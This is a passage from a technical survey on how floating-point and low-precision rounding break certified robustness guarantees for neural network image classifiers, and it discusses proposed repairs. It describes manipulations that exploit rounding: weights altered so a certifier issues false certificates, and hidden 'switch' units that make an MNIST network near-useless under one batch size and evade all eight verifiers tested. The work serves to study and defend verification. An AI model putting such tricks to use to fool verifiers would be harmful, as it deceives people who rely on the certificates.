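The smoothing results are the least convincing. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them, and they point out that a changed majority among a limited number of noisy copies may be due to chance rather than an adversarial example. The attack also tried 1,000 perturbations per image, which made a chance success more likely. The published rates fit this explanation. Using more copies reduces sampling error but not rounding error, and at the highest noise level, the rate fell from 21.11% with 100 copies to 4.79% with 10,000.

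To fix this, Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic that rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up after every operation. One third, for instance, becomes the interval between the two floating-point numbers on either side of it. The final interval always contains the exact radius, and its lower end is used as the certificate. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to 0% under both standards. They did not test the fix on neural networks.

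### Honest models and manipulated ones

Interval arithmetic makes the calculation of the radius reliable, but it doesn't account for rounding in the network itself. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much this rounding matters, using a certifier that divides the margin by a proved Lipschitz constant. The certifier works in exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from the network's rounding.

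For ordinary networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii researchers normally report, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search over 8-bit images found no false certificate for any test image.

The result changed when Murray altered the weights of an MNIST network, adding one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large values cause large rounding errors that remain after the cancellation. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but 24 of them were false. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where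 they made up 7.9% of the certificates issued. The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss adversarial examples.

If a network comes from a trusted source, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic matters little compared with the usual looseness of a certificate. It becomes serious when the person supplying the network benefits from a good certificate. Voráček and Hein's classifiers fail under perturbations a third the size of their certified radius, an error too large for a cautious user to fix by ignoring the last few digits of the radius.

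### Adding the rounding error to the certificate

Murray also offers a repair for the network's rounding. Since the computed network has jumps, the repair keeps the constant L of the ideal network and adds a separate limit E on the rounding errors in the margin, both at x₀ and anywhere in the ball. The prediction holds up to radius r if

m(x₀) > L·r + E.

The same idea works when the input first passes through a preprocessor h. The earlier bound for pipelines, which used the largest distance D(r) that h's output can move, becomes m(h(x₀)) > L·D(r) + E, with L and E computed for the ball of radius D(r) around h(x₀). This extension is not in Murray's paper, and it assumes that the analyst can bound D(r) for the preprocessor as the computer runs it.

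The table shows the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified. In the last column, the certifier also runs a 64-bit copy of the network to measure how much rounding occurs at each image, which gives a smaller E.

| Data and l2 radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
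| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its images have large norms compared with the radius, and the bound on rounding error grows with the size of the input. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing. ERAN, an existing verifier that also accounts for rounding, reached 90.46% on MNIST in its 32-bit mode but only 0.02% on each of the other two datasets, even though it had to cover a smaller set of perturbations.

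Another approach is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the verifiers returned a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%. One test involved SoftSign, an activation function that should never decrease. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at an input of 15 to about 0.93749994 at an input three millionths higher.

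### The same network on different machines

A rounding bound also has to match the machine that runs the network. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms, which varies with the hardware, the library and the number of images processed at once. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch and found that their rounding errors differed, so they searched for adversarial examples separately for each one.

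Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built an attack that exploits rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. If a unit adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴, the result is 512. If it adds 2²⁴ first, then the ones, then −2²⁴, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Interval arithmetic that follows the first order returns exactly 512, which excludes the 0 that the second order produces. Its bounds are reliable only if it uses the same order and precision as the deployed program.

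They used such units as hidden switches in an MNIST network. On one graphics card setup, a network with one of these switches was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate in batches of ten. All eight verifiers they tested missed a switch that responds to a change in precision. All eight also missed the hardest order-based switch, although no machine in the tests triggered it.

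### Networks in low precision

Many systems now store weights and intermediate values in 8 bits or fewer to save memory and time. This rounding is deliberate and much coarser than ordinary floating-point rounding. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) tested it on a small CIFAR-10 network and reports that a 4-bit version chosen for its good accuracy changed 16.68% of the original's predictions on held-out images. The changes were concentrated near the original's decision boundary. A certificate for the full-precision network therefore does not automatically hold for its compressed version.

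Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, prove limits on how much the two versions' outputs can differ. Each unit in the compressed network rounds its value and then clips it to a fixed range. Their method encloses this staircase function between two parallel lines and passes the result to the next layer. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, a refined version of the method gave limits 70% to 85% narrower than an earlier method for the two smallest input ranges, but the earlier method was better for larger ranges. Such a limit could replace E in a certificate for the compressed network.

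Certification tools sometimes use low precision too. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents PANDA, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a network passed a CROWN robustness check. These proofs are a cryptographic way to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. The proof system rounds the numbers in the check, and in the paper's measurements its output bounds differed from CROWN's by less than 10%. The paper does not prove that a network that passes the check is still robust when its own numbers are rounded.
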